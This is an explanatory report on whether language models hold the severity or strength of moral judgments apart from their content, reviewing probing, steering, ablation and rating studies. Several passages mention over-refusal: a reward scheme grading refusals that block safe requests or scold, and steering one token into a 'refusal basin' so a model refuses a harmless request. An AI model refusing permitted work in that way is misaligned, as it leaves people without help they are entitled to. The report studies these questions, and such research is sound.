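# Do language models represent how strongly they judge separately from what they judge?

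## What is the difference between what a model judges and how strongly?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue passages of text by training on a very large amount of it. People now also use these models to judge whether an act was wrong, grade an essay, or decide whether a post may stay on a website. Each judgment has a content, which includes what the model judges, the standard it applies (harm, fairness, manners and so on), and whether the verdict is for or against. It also has a strength, though that term is less precise. Researchers who study the inside of these models can ask whether a model holds content and strength in separable parts of its internal state, so that one could change without the other. Four small cases show why the difference matters.

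| | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong against property | Keeping a banknote found in the street | Emptying a pensioner's savings |
| Wrong against a person | Insulting a colleague | Breaking a colleague's arm |

Acts in the same row are of the same kind but differ in how bad they are, while acts in the same column differ in kind but are roughly equally bad. Few people would call an insult and a kept banknote exactly equal. The verdict is "wrong" in all four cells, so a model that only sorted acts into right and wrong would treat them alike.

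*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which varies how close an observer is to a wrongdoer, uses the same design with a larger grid. It defines severity as the degree of harm in a wrongdoing and pairs each of three crime types with four levels of severity: minor, moderate, major and critical.

### Four things "strongly" can mean

Severity is how bad (or good) the model thinks something is. A model might write, "On a scale from 0 to 10, keeping the banknote is a 2." Confidence is how sure the model is, or says it is, that its answer is right, as in "I am 95% sure that keeping it was wrong." Expressed force is how emphatic or emotional the wording is, as in "Keeping that money is utterly shameful!" Response strength is how far the model goes in acting on the judgment. It might refuse a request or recommend a punishment, as in "I won't help you explain this away, and your employer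 should dismiss you."

Certainty, seriousness and intensity of language can differ, and in ordinary moral talk they often do. Someone can be certain that keeping the banknote was wrong and still think it hardly matters. Someone can also be unsure about something grave. If the pensioner's son emptied her account, he may have had her permission, but if he did not have it, he did something terrible. A police report describes the broken arm in flat prose, while people quarrelling over an insult can fill a page with exclamation marks. A model's refusals may not match the seriousness of the act either. It may help a novelist with a scene in which one colleague breaks another's arm, yet decline to write an insult addressed to a real person.

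Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, measured three of the four in the same models on the same requests. The test set held 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, which Gondil sorted into five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse, then rated its confidence and the request's harm, each from 1 to 5. Gondil then sent the request again in a fresh conversation and recorded the model's response. The models refused 0.3% of borderline requests (level 3) and 57% of "likely harmful" ones (level 4), so response strength here seems to jump at a threshold rather than rise steadily with severity. Confidence followed a different pattern, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave the highest confidence rating to 80% of its wrong predictions. That rating, though, measures confidence about the model's own future behaviour, not about whether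 the request is wrong.

How strongly a model expresses a judgment also needs its own measure. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and separately coded whether the model complied, what reason it gave, and how it worded the refusal. A model withholds the same help whether it cites its guidelines or calls the request unethical, but ethical reasons put the blame on the user, and most of the models gave ethical reasons.

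Other scales mix what a model judges with how strongly it judges it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) has a judge model grade refusals from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a shutdown). The top grade covers responses that block even safe neighbouring requests, and also responses that moralise or scold. A narrow refusal in a scolding tone would therefore seem to get a 5, as would a polite one that shuts down the whole topic. The prompt uses "severity" for this quantity, referring to the severity of the refusal rather than that of the thing refused.

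Researchers were separating these two properties before today's models existed. In *Polarity and Intensity*, Tian, Lai and Moore (2018) split sentiment scores, which run from −3 (strongly negative) to +3 (strongly positive), into their sign and their distance from zero. In their scheme, +3.0 and −2.75 have opposite polarity but the same intensity, "strong". They compared this split to valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (excited or calm), the two standard dimensions in the psychology of emotion. In this report's terms, the sign belongs to content and the distance to strength. A single number can represent both, so the fact that a person can separate two properties on paper is no evidence that a model stores them separately. The score also doesn't record what kind of wrong is being judged.

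### Where degree decides the outcome

Checking only whether a judge ranks things sensibly misses how harsh or lenient it is, as grading shows most plainly. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese-language exam essays from 0 to 1000. All 12 correlated with human marks to about the same extent, between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and the most lenient differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays. On a set of English essays, the models spread over 15–33% of the score range, while two trained humans differed by about 1%. For a student near a pass mark, that offset matters far more than the correlation. In the worst case, the false-fail share was 56%, which fell to 10% after calibration against human-marked essays.

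Educational researchers also call this harshness "severity," but their meaning differs slightly from the one defined above. A model may give a low mark because it judges the essay to be worse, or because it assigns a lower number to the same judgment. Scores alone can't distinguish these cases, which is one reason to look inside the model.

Content moderation depends on how severe a risk is, because platforms differ in how much they tolerate. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a moderation model that outputs a risk category and a severity score from 0 to 100. A strict platform might remove posts that score 20 or more, a moderate one 40 or more, and a loose one 60 or more. If a post insulting a colleague scored 30, only the strict platform would remove it, even though the model's judgement of the post would be the same for all three.

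Ding and colleagues also tried to adapt ordinary safe-or-unsafe moderators to the three regimes by moving the cut-off on the probability assigned to the word "unsafe", but the results were poor. Qwen3Guard's F1, an accuracy score that counts both misses and false alarms, fell by 19.2% between the strict regime and the loose one. A plausible explanation is that this probability reflects confidence, which is a poor measure of severity because a moderator can have high confidence that a mild insult breaks a rule.

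Decisions about refusing have also moved from a yes-or-no choice towards degrees. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During training, each answer's reward is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the safety policy gets a safety score of 0, which makes the reward 0, while a minor violation only reduces it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models separates the factors further, listing the probability that an action leads to harm, the severity of the harm (including whether it can be reversed) and the number of people affected. These documents describe what developers ask for, and other methods are needed to find out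 whether the trained model represents such quantities separately.

### How researchers read and change a hidden state

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a list of numbers for each one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe this list as a shared channel: each layer of the network reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. The list as it stands after a given layer is the hidden state. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, it has 1,024 numbers. Suppose instead, purely for illustration, that a model has only two, and that after some layer the four wrongs produce these hidden states:

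| Wrong | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| Keeping the banknote | (2, 1) |
| Emptying the savings | (2, 5) |
| Insulting the colleague | (−2, 1) |
| Breaking the colleague's arm | (−2, 5) |

A direction is a line through the space of hidden states along which some property varies. Here the kind of wrong varies with the first number and severity with the second. In real models, a direction usually mixes many of the numbers.

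A linear probe is a predictor that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on examples with known labels. With weights 0 and 1, the probe outputs 1, 5, 1, 5 for the table, which are the severity values.

A difference-of-means vector is easier to compute. The two severe wrongs have a mean of (0, 5) and the two mild ones have a mean of (0, 1), so the severity vector is the difference, (0, 4). The same subtraction between the property wrongs and the personal ones gives (4, 0) as the vector for kind.

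Steering means adding a vector to the hidden state while the model runs, to see how its output changes. The hidden state *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the vector and α is a number that sets how much of it is added. Adding (0, 4) to the banknote's (2, 1) gives (2, 5), the state for the emptied savings. If later layers use the second number as severity, the model should now treat the banknote as a grave wrong, but still one against property. Halving α gives (2, 3), halfway between the two states.

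Ablation removes a direction instead. It replaces the hidden state *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*, where *w* is the direction scaled to length 1 and *h*·*w* measures how far *h* extends along it. Ablating severity moves the banknote and the savings to (2, 0), and the insult and the broken arm to (−2, 0). The toy model's hidden states still differ between property and persons, but no longer between mild and grave.

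Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions. We multiply the vectors number by number, add the results, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (0, 4) and (4, 0), the cosine similarity is 0, which means they are at a right angle. If the severity vector were (3, 4) instead, its cosine similarity with (4, 0) would be (3×4 + 4×0) / (5×4) = 0.6. Steering the banknote with that vector would move it to (5, 5), which would also change the kind of wrong that any later layer read from the first number.

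### What each method can establish

All of this assumes that the property lies along a straight line. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect evidence for and against linearity. Gender, sentiment and truthfulness have looked linear in some models, whereas days of the week lie on a circle. The choice of labels matters too. In a model trained on Othello games, linear probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%. A failed probe for severity might therefore mean that the model doesn't represent severity, or that it represents a related quantity instead, such as how many people an act hurts.

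A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues stress that a layer can contain leftover information that no later computation reads. The probe may also have learned something that is only correlated with the label. In the four-wrong example, both severe acts would be crimes and the insult probably would not, so a "severity" probe could be detecting crime instead. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a probe with one trained on random labels, which exposes probes that succeed only because they are flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. Telling severity from crime would instead require cases where the two differ.

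A probe can read the right quantity from a model's hidden states without finding a direction that controls the model. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tested this on a toy network and on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. Ordinary least-squares probes read their target, but intervening along their directions did not have the corresponding effect on the model. Probes with a penalty on large weights controlled the model much better when the researchers used intervention results to set the penalty.

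Showing that the model uses the information therefore requires an intervention. If steering along a direction reliably changes a model's severity ratings, that direction has a causal influence on them. How it influences them remains open, because the added vector may shift several properties at once or affect the output through a route the model does not normally use. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that works for one model or task may fail for another.

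Ablation can also mislead, because a model may store the same information more than once. Suppose the toy model stored severity twice, so that the broken arm had the hidden state (−2, 5, 5). Deleting the second number would disable the original probe, but a new probe could read severity from the third without loss. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found this pattern in small sequence models on tasks such as tracking open brackets. In one case, a probe scored 0.987 before the ablation and a refitted probe scored 0.988 after it. Deleting one direction therefore doesn't prove whether the model needs the information, whether or not performance drops. Jiang's remedy is to keep deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance. This lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, while deleting equally many random directions lowered it by less than 0.03. None of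 these tasks involved moral judgment, but the same problem can arise with any information that a model stores more than once.

Cosine similarity is the easiest of these numbers to over-interpret, because two directions can be nearly at right angles without representing independent properties. Lee and colleagues point out that even random directions are nearly at right angles when the space has many dimensions. With 1,024 numbers in the hidden state, the typical cosine similarity between two random directions is about 0.03 in size. Two meaningless vectors would therefore usually have a cosine similarity near zero, so finding the same for "severity" and "kind of wrong" isn't enough to show that a model represents them separately. Any case for that also has to rest on interventions.

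## What would show that strength is represented separately?

The toy hidden states for the banknote, the savings, the insult and the broken arm had a number reserved for severity. A real model may instead have a single quantity that runs from strongly against to strongly for. It would still give sensible severity ratings, because "slightly wrong" and "very wrong" are different points on that scale. We can tell these two arrangements apart using probes, angles and steering, but only if the experiment avoids some mistakes.

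### One number or two

In the one-number model, the sign of a single number is the verdict and its distance from zero is the strength. In the two-number model, verdict and strength are separate numbers, and either can change without the other changing. Peabody's *Two components in bipolar scales* (1962) drew the same distinction for questionnaire scales that extend both ways from a neutral point, and called the components direction and extremeness.

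The difference only shows up with good acts as well as wrongs:

| Act | One-number model | Two-number model (verdict, strength) |
|---|---|---|
| Emptying a pensioner's savings | −2 | (−1, 2) |
| Keeping a found banknote | −1 | (−1, 1) |
| Handing the banknote in | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Giving a kidney to a stranger | 2 | (1, 2) |

Multiplying the two numbers in the last column gives the number in the middle column. Both models therefore contain the same information about these four acts, and asking for ratings would never distinguish them, but they represent that information with different geometry.

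One test is whether a linear probe can read strength regardless of sign. Under the one-number model, a linear probe can only output a multiple of that number plus a constant. This lets it read the verdict and, among wrongs alone, the severity. It can't read strength across all four acts, where the values are 2, 1, 1 and 2, because the best-fitting straight line through them is flat at 1.5 and explains none of the variation. Under the two-number model, a probe that reads only the second number gets all four right.

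The two models also differ in the angles between vectors. Subtracting the mild case from the strong one gives one strength vector for the wrongs and another for the good acts. In the one-number model these are −1 and +1, so their cosine similarity is −1. In the two-number model both are (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is +1. The vector from the average wrong to the average good act is (2, 0) in the two-number model, at right angles to the strength vector, while in the one-number model all these vectors lie on the same line. The right angle is specific to this example, though. Two numbers can vary independently along directions 60° apart, and a probe can still read each of them by cancelling out the other's contribution.

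Steering gives the sharpest contrast. Suppose a researcher repeatedly adds a vector that points away from "grave wrong" to make the model judge the emptied savings less harshly. If the model uses one number, −2 becomes −1, then 0, then 1, and the model ends up approving of the theft. If it uses two, (−1, 2) becomes (−1, 1) and then (−1, 0), and the model still judges the theft wrong but too trivial to mention. In the one-number model, adding −1 makes the kept banknote worse and the kidney donation less good, whereas adding (0, 1) in the two-number model strengthens both judgments. The researcher has to add the same vector each time, because multiplying the single number by two would also strengthen both judgments, turning −1 into −2 and 1 into 2, without any second number.

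Some choices are easy to tell apart only in the two-number model. A lifeguard who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers does nothing clearly right or wrong by choosing, yet the choice is grave. Choosing tea over coffee isn't right or wrong either, but it is trivial. A single number would put both choices near zero, while two numbers can give them the same neutral verdict and different strengths. The difference is arguably in stakes rather than severity, since neither choice is bad. Such cases still test whether the second number can be high when the verdict is near zero.

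### How one quantity can look like two

Researchers often look for axes in hidden states with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most. This direction is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction, at right angles to all earlier ones, that captures the most remaining variance. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that the patterns this method produces can look intuitive and still mislead. This can happen with moral judgments.

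Suppose a model holds a judgment as a single number *s*, but along a bent line, so that each judgment sits at the point (*s*, 0.5*s*²):

| Judgment | *s* | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Very wrong | −2 | (−2, 2) |
| Slightly wrong | −1 | (−1, 0.5) |
| Neutral | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Slightly good | 1 | (1, 0.5) |
| Very good | 2 | (2, 2) |

The first coordinates have a mean of 0 and a variance of (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2. The second coordinates have a mean of 1 and differ from it by 1, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 1, so their variance is 3.5/5 = 0.7. The covariance between the coordinates is zero because the contributions from the wrongs and the good acts cancel out, so principal component analysis returns the two coordinates unchanged. The first component equals *s* and accounts for 2/2.7, or 74%, of the variance. The second tracks *s*² and accounts for the other 26%.

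That second component is completely determined by *s*, so there is still only one quantity. On a plot, though, it looks just like an intensity axis because it is high at both extremes, low in the middle and uncorrelated with the verdict. A linear probe for strength would now succeed too, since it can read the second coordinate. The angle between steps also becomes ambiguous. The step from slightly wrong to very wrong is (−1, 1.5), and the step from slightly good to very good is (1, 1.5). Their cosine similarity is (−1 + 2.25)/3.25 = 0.38, between the −1 of a straight line and the +1 of the two-number model.

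Statisticians know this pattern well. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses it in the 2005 roll-call votes of the US House of Representatives, where mapping legislators by how similarly they voted produces a horseshoe. The paper mentions hundreds of other examples.

In language models, such curves can arise from how often words occur near each other. For historical years, this depends mostly on how far apart the years are. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under this condition, simple models that assign each word a list of numbers will place the words on a curve. If the scale has two ends, the first component is a sine wave, with opposite values at the ends, and the second is a cosine, with the same value at both. If the association between words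 shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 over half the length of the scale, the paper's formulas give the second component 43% as much variance as the first, compared with 35% in the example above.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in large language models too, though they tested time and geography rather than wrongs. Words for wrongs may well behave similarly, since "assault" presumably appears closer to "murder" in text than "littering" does. A curve might therefore explain both the second component researchers have found in models' value judgments and the high emotional arousal often found at both ends of valence, and this explanation would have to be ruled out in each case.

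### Ordered quantities in real models

The best-documented curve comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters in the current line. A linear probe predicted that count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). Yet the average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 lay on a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. Needing several components therefore doesn't show that a model represents several properties. When the researchers replaced the part of the hidden state that encoded the count with the average for a different count, the model's line breaks changed to match, which shows that the model used the curve.

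According to Gurnee and colleagues, training could produce a bent line because a curve can keep 150 counts distinguishable using hidden states of similar length, whereas a straight line would require some very long ones. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) suggest that a bend also lets later layers compute more. A linear readout can recover a value *z* from a straight line, but from a suitable curve it can also recover *z*². Squaring a signed moral judgment removes its sign and leaves a measure of its strength, so training could favour a bent judgment axis for this reason. Later layers would then use the second component as intensity, even though intensity could never change without the judgment itself changing.

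Curves like this appear for many ordered concepts. In GPT-2 small, Modell and colleagues found that the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers moved the hidden state gradually from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

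Some other quantities have less orderly representations. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined bracket nesting, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in three open models. For bracket depth and table columns, one component captured over 90% of the variance among the average representations of each value. Indentation usually needed two or three components. Number size needed four or five and showed no clear order along them, although a linear probe could still partly predict it. Bassi and Tomar suggest that representations are more orderly when the value can be read off the token itself. If so, severity is more likely to resemble number size, because a model has to work it out from the meaning of a whole description.

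Even cases that look clear need checking. For bracket depth in Gemma-2-2B, the average for depth 0 pointed in its own direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. That single component mostly separates "no brackets" from "some brackets". A severity component could fail in the same way, by separating wrongs from harmless acts but carrying little information about how bad the wrongs are.

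A model may also have a well-ordered scale but not use it to answer. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) found that two models spaced numbers, durations and distances roughly logarithmically, so 1 and 2 were farther apart than 11 and 12. Yet both models did no better than chance when asked which of two durations or distances was larger. For numbers, steering along the magnitude direction in early layers had 4.1 times the effect of steering along random directions. In later layers, where the ordering was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2.

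Gurnee and colleagues also give an example of two quantities represented separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word to determine whether that word fits. Late in the network, the averages for these two counts lay in subspaces at right angles to each other. The two counts vary independently in real text, since a long word can come up at any point in a line. A simple boundary between "fits" and "doesn't fit" in the combined space ranked a random real line break above a random non-break 91% of the time. A comparable test for moral judgment would use acts covering every combination of verdict and strength. If the two were represented separately, the hidden states would spread over an area instead of following a curve.

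### When every example is a wrong

Severity datasets often contain only wrongs. The grid of crimes in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, for instance, ranges from minor to critical and includes no good acts. This is sensible for rating wrongs, but a probe trained on such a set can't distinguish the two models.

If the one-number model is true, a severity probe trained on the kept banknote (−1) and the emptied savings (−2) can fit both perfectly with a weight of −1, which gives severities of 1 and 2. But this probe is a verdict probe with its sign flipped. It outputs −1 for the returned banknote and −2 for the kidney donation, so it ranks the donation as the least severe wrong on the list.

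A probe trained to predict the severity of wrong acts can be tested on good acts. If its output rises as the acts get better, the probe has found strength regardless of verdict, as the two-number model predicts, though a bent line would give the same result. If the output falls, the probe has found the signed judgment. If it stays flat, which neither model predicts, the language model may represent badness as a separate quantity that is close to zero for anything that isn't wrong. That quantity would still be useful for controlling severity, but it wouldn't be a general measure of how strongly the language model judges.

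Adding harmless acts doesn't solve the problem. They score zero on both signed judgment and severity, so severity is still the signed judgment with its sign reversed across the whole set, and the reversed verdict probe still fits it perfectly.

### Could strength be the length of the hidden state?

Strength suggests size, so perhaps the direction of a hidden state carries the content of a judgment and its length carries the strength. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested a related idea in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to tell true from false, positive from negative and toxic from non-toxic. One set of probes used the raw hidden states, another used the same states rescaled to length 1, and a third used only the length. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

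| Dataset | Raw | Rescaled to length 1 | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truth) | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 84.0% | 83.9% | 53.1% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 88.5% | 88.4% | 47.9% |

The other models gave similar results. Rescaling never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points, and length-only probes scored between 45% and 58%, where guessing would give about 50%.

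This shows that length doesn't encode the verdict, but it largely leaves open whether length encodes strength. If length did encode strength, and the positive and negative reviews were about equally strong, a length-only probe should still be at chance on "positive or negative", which is what Aparin and Gaintseva found. A direct test would measure whether a length-only probe can distinguish mild reviews from extreme ones, but their reviews weren't labeled by strength.

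Their steering results have the same gap, because for sentiment they measured the share of continuations that were positive, but not how positive they were. They rotated every hidden state to the same chosen angle with the concept's direction, then varied only its length. Across the lengths they tried, the success of steering changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. Under strong steering, length affected fluency much more than it affected success. At the strongest setting, making the states 20% longer cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 152 to 84 times its normal value, though a model at that level is still badly broken. Under mild steering, length hardly affected fluency.

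There are better reasons to doubt that length carries strength. A hidden state has only one length, which depends on every property the model represents at that point. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt can have a disproportionately long hidden state whatever the text is about. Models also typically rescale hidden states before each layer processes them, which discards most of the information in the length.

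The length of the whole vector is easy to confuse with the distance along one direction. If we add a third number, 40, to the toy hidden states to represent everything else in the text, the kept banknote is (2, 1, 40) and the emptied savings are (2, 5, 40). Their lengths are 40.06 and 40.36, a difference of less than 1%, but their positions along the severity direction are 1 and 5. Rescaling both vectors to length 1 leaves the ratio between those positions almost unchanged. So when a length-normalised probe works as well as a raw one, this is no evidence against a severity direction, which may produce that same result.

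Length within a small subspace is a more promising candidate. For the character count, Gurnee and colleagues describe the position on the curve as the model's estimate, and the length of the hidden state within the six-dimensional subspace as its confidence in that estimate. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) uses a similar scheme for grammar. Its probe learns a subspace in which the distance between two words encodes whether a grammatical relation links them, and the direction encodes which relation it is. Moral judgments could work like this, with direction encoding the kind of wrong and distance from the centre encoding its severity. But that distance might instead measure confidence, as in the character count.

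### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

1. **Decodable.** A linear probe predicts severity for acts outside its training set, and does better than a probe trained on random labels. It may still be reading something that merely goes with severity, such as the signed judgment or the model's confidence.

2. **Decodable across kinds of content.** A probe trained on wrongs against property also ranks wrongs against persons correctly, which makes a topic-specific cue less likely. The harder version trains on wrongs and tests on good acts. A signed judgment fails it, but a bent line can pass.

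3. **Different directions.** The vector from mild to severe wrongs points somewhere other than the verdict vector, and has a high cosine similarity with the vector from slightly to very good acts. Noise alone can pull two estimates of the same direction apart, so researchers should also compute the severity vector twice, from separate halves of the data, and use the agreement between the halves as a benchmark. An intermediate value such as 0.38 doesn't settle the matter, because a curve can produce it.

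4. **Selective control both ways.** Adding the strength vector makes ratings of wrongs worse and ratings of good acts better, while the verdicts and the kind of wrong stay as they were. Adding the verdict vector changes the verdict and leaves the strength alone. Each half needs its own experiment, because an intervention on severity that leaves the verdict intact may simply have been too weak to carry a grave wrong past zero. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that try to isolate one attribute of an entity from its others, applies the same principle to facts: a method has to change the target attribute and also leave the rest alone.

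5. **Control that survives later layers.** The change persists through the rest of the network, and later computation uses it as severity.

The last test is the hardest, partly because later layers can correct an intervention. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that layers tend to move altered hidden states back towards the regions, or "basins", that ordinary text produces. In their account, steering works when it moves a state from one basin to another. Llama 3 8B Instruct had separate basins for refusing and complying, and moving a single token's hidden state into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. If severity has basins too, later layers might cancel a small intervention, while a slightly larger one might change the severity abruptly.

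Correction of this kind can make one quantity behave like two. As a simplification, suppose later layers move every state to the nearest point on the bent line from the five-judgment example. Adding (0, 1.5) to "slightly wrong" gives (−1, 2), and the nearest point on the line is at *s* = −1.77. The same push moves "slightly good" to *s* = 1.77. Both judgments become stronger without changing verdict, as they would if the model had a separate strength number. Neutral acts distinguish the two cases. The push moves a neutral act to (0, 1.5), where the nearest points on the line are *s* = −1 and *s* = 1, so the act would become slightly wrong or slightly good, whereas it would stay neutral if strength were a separate number.

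A further question is whether later layers use the changed value as severity. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained models to keep a written record of a state while applying a series of moves to it. They then altered the hidden state behind one entry without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the next state followed from the altered entry 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit had supplied a state that the model computed from, rather than the answer itself.

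Ordinary steering did much worse by this standard. When Shih and colleagues steered a model to translate into Spanish and to convert text to the past tense, the vectors that worked were 26 and 77 times as large as the natural difference between the hidden states. At natural size, they had almost no effect. A severity vector could likewise force higher ratings without making the model treat the act as worse. After raising the severity of keeping a banknote, a researcher should therefore ask for a new rating and also ask other questions, such as whether keeping it is worse than insulting a colleague or what penalty would be fair. The answers should fit the new severity and still depend on the question.

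These checks should cover the whole answer. When McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, the model explicitly interrupted itself and started again in 3.8% of cases, while the steering was still on.

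## Do models' ratings show content and strength coming apart?

All five tests need access to a model's hidden states, which the companies behind most leading models don't provide. Ratings are much easier to collect. If one model reacts to the same things as people but twice as strongly, and another reacts as strongly as people but to different things, then content and strength vary separately between models. Ratings give only indirect evidence on whether the two are separate within any one model.

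### Right concern, wrong strength

In the workshop study *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, Chun (2026) tried to measure these two kinds of error separately. Forty judge models (models used to score text) rated 3,032 English social media comments from −5 (strongly harmful to the group in question) to +5 (strongly supportive). The comments came from Measuring Hate Speech, a collection that human annotators had already rated.

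Chun placed each comment in a space with six moral axes. The axes come from moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, which sorts moral concerns into foundations such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of 50 categories of target group, Chun estimated how each axis predicts the severity people assign. The six weights form a vector *R*, the human "demand". A model's ratings give a second vector *C*, its "response".

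Two scores compare the vectors. Moral orientation is (1 + cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between *C* and *R*. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 0 when they are opposite. Calibration error is the root-mean-square difference between their six weights, which is the square root of the average squared difference. Chun treats orientation as a measure of what a judge reacts to, and calibration error as a measure of how far off the strength of its reaction is.

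Each data point is one annotator or one model in one category. Calibration error fell by 1.32 for each unit of orientation among human annotators, but by only 0.27 among models. Chun concludes that people who attend to the right concerns also react with the right strength, while in models the two vary more independently. The poster's headline is that judge models "decouple" the two, but the abstract of *Moral Orientation and Calibration* calls them "more separable". Chun proposes that people learn both together, while models learn moral concepts in pre-training and response strength in later tuning. The study is observational, so it doesn't test this explanation. Comparing models before and after tuning would test it more directly.

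### Calibration error also depends on direction

The main problem is that calibration error doesn't measure strength alone. Suppose there are only two axes, and people's ratings depend only on care:

| | Care | Loyalty | Orientation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.5 | 0 | | |
| Judge A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Judge B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Judge A reacts to the right concern twice as strongly as people do. Judge B reacts to the wrong concern, but its vector is exactly as long as the human one. Judge B still gets the larger calibration error. The reason is in the formula, which for six axes expands to:

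6 × (calibration error)² = |*C*|² + |*R*|² − 2|*C*||*R*| cos θ

Here |*C*| and |*R*| are the lengths of the vectors. Because the last term contains the angle, the error falls as orientation rises even if a judge's strength is unrelated to its direction. Turning *C* from the opposite direction to the same direction as *R* lowers the error by 0.82 times the length of the shorter vector. If that length is 0.33, the average slope is −0.27, the slope Chun found for models. So the shallow slope might only mean that models' scores respond weakly to the six axes.

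Noise could also make the human slope steeper. The study has about 13,000 observations per model, but a single annotator presumably rated few comments in any category. A vector estimated from little data tends to be too long and to point the wrong way, so low orientation and high error would appear together.

Even without these problems, a shallower slope wouldn't by itself show weaker coupling. The slope measures how much the error changes with orientation, while R² measures how well orientation predicts the error. R² was 0.76 for models and 0.56 for people, which corresponds to correlations of about −0.87 and −0.75. If "coupled" means that one score predicts the other, the scores were more tightly coupled in models than in people, although the formula guarantees some correlation in both.

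A better test would compare orientation with the ratio |*C*|/|*R*|. The ratio is 2 for Judge A and 1 for Judge B, and it can take any value at any angle. Chun lists separability among the study's limitations as "a testable hypothesis". That seems right to me only in the sense that this test still has to be done.

The formula is also relevant to the "orientation gap", which Chun considers the hardest failure to detect. In this failure, a judge reacts to the wrong concerns but has a low calibration error. Of 13 models that looked well aligned in their median category, 12 had an orientation gap in at least one category. But when two vectors are at least 90 degrees apart, the error can be small only if both are short. These may be categories where the six axes explain little about anyone's ratings, which would also make the direction hard to estimate.

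### Harshness that correlations miss

If the vectors are regression weights, as the description suggests, they leave out a simpler kind of strength: how harsh a judge is overall. If a judge scored every comment one point more harmful, its vector would not change. The 219-point gap between the harshest and most lenient of Sunkavalli's essay judges is an average difference of this kind.

Correlation doesn't reflect such differences, because adding or subtracting a constant leaves it unchanged. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 had correlations of 0.51 and 0.53 with the human marks, but the newer version scored the same essays 133 points lower on average. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave scores 125 points higher than Nova Lite's, though their correlations were similar, at 0.50 and 0.47.

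These models differed in what they rewarded as well as in how harshly they marked. In Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variation in scores, overall harshness accounted for 16.7% and disagreement between judges about particular essays for 14.3%. Correlation with human marks doesn't rule out such disagreement, since two judges can each correlate at about 0.5 with those marks and still rank the essays differently.

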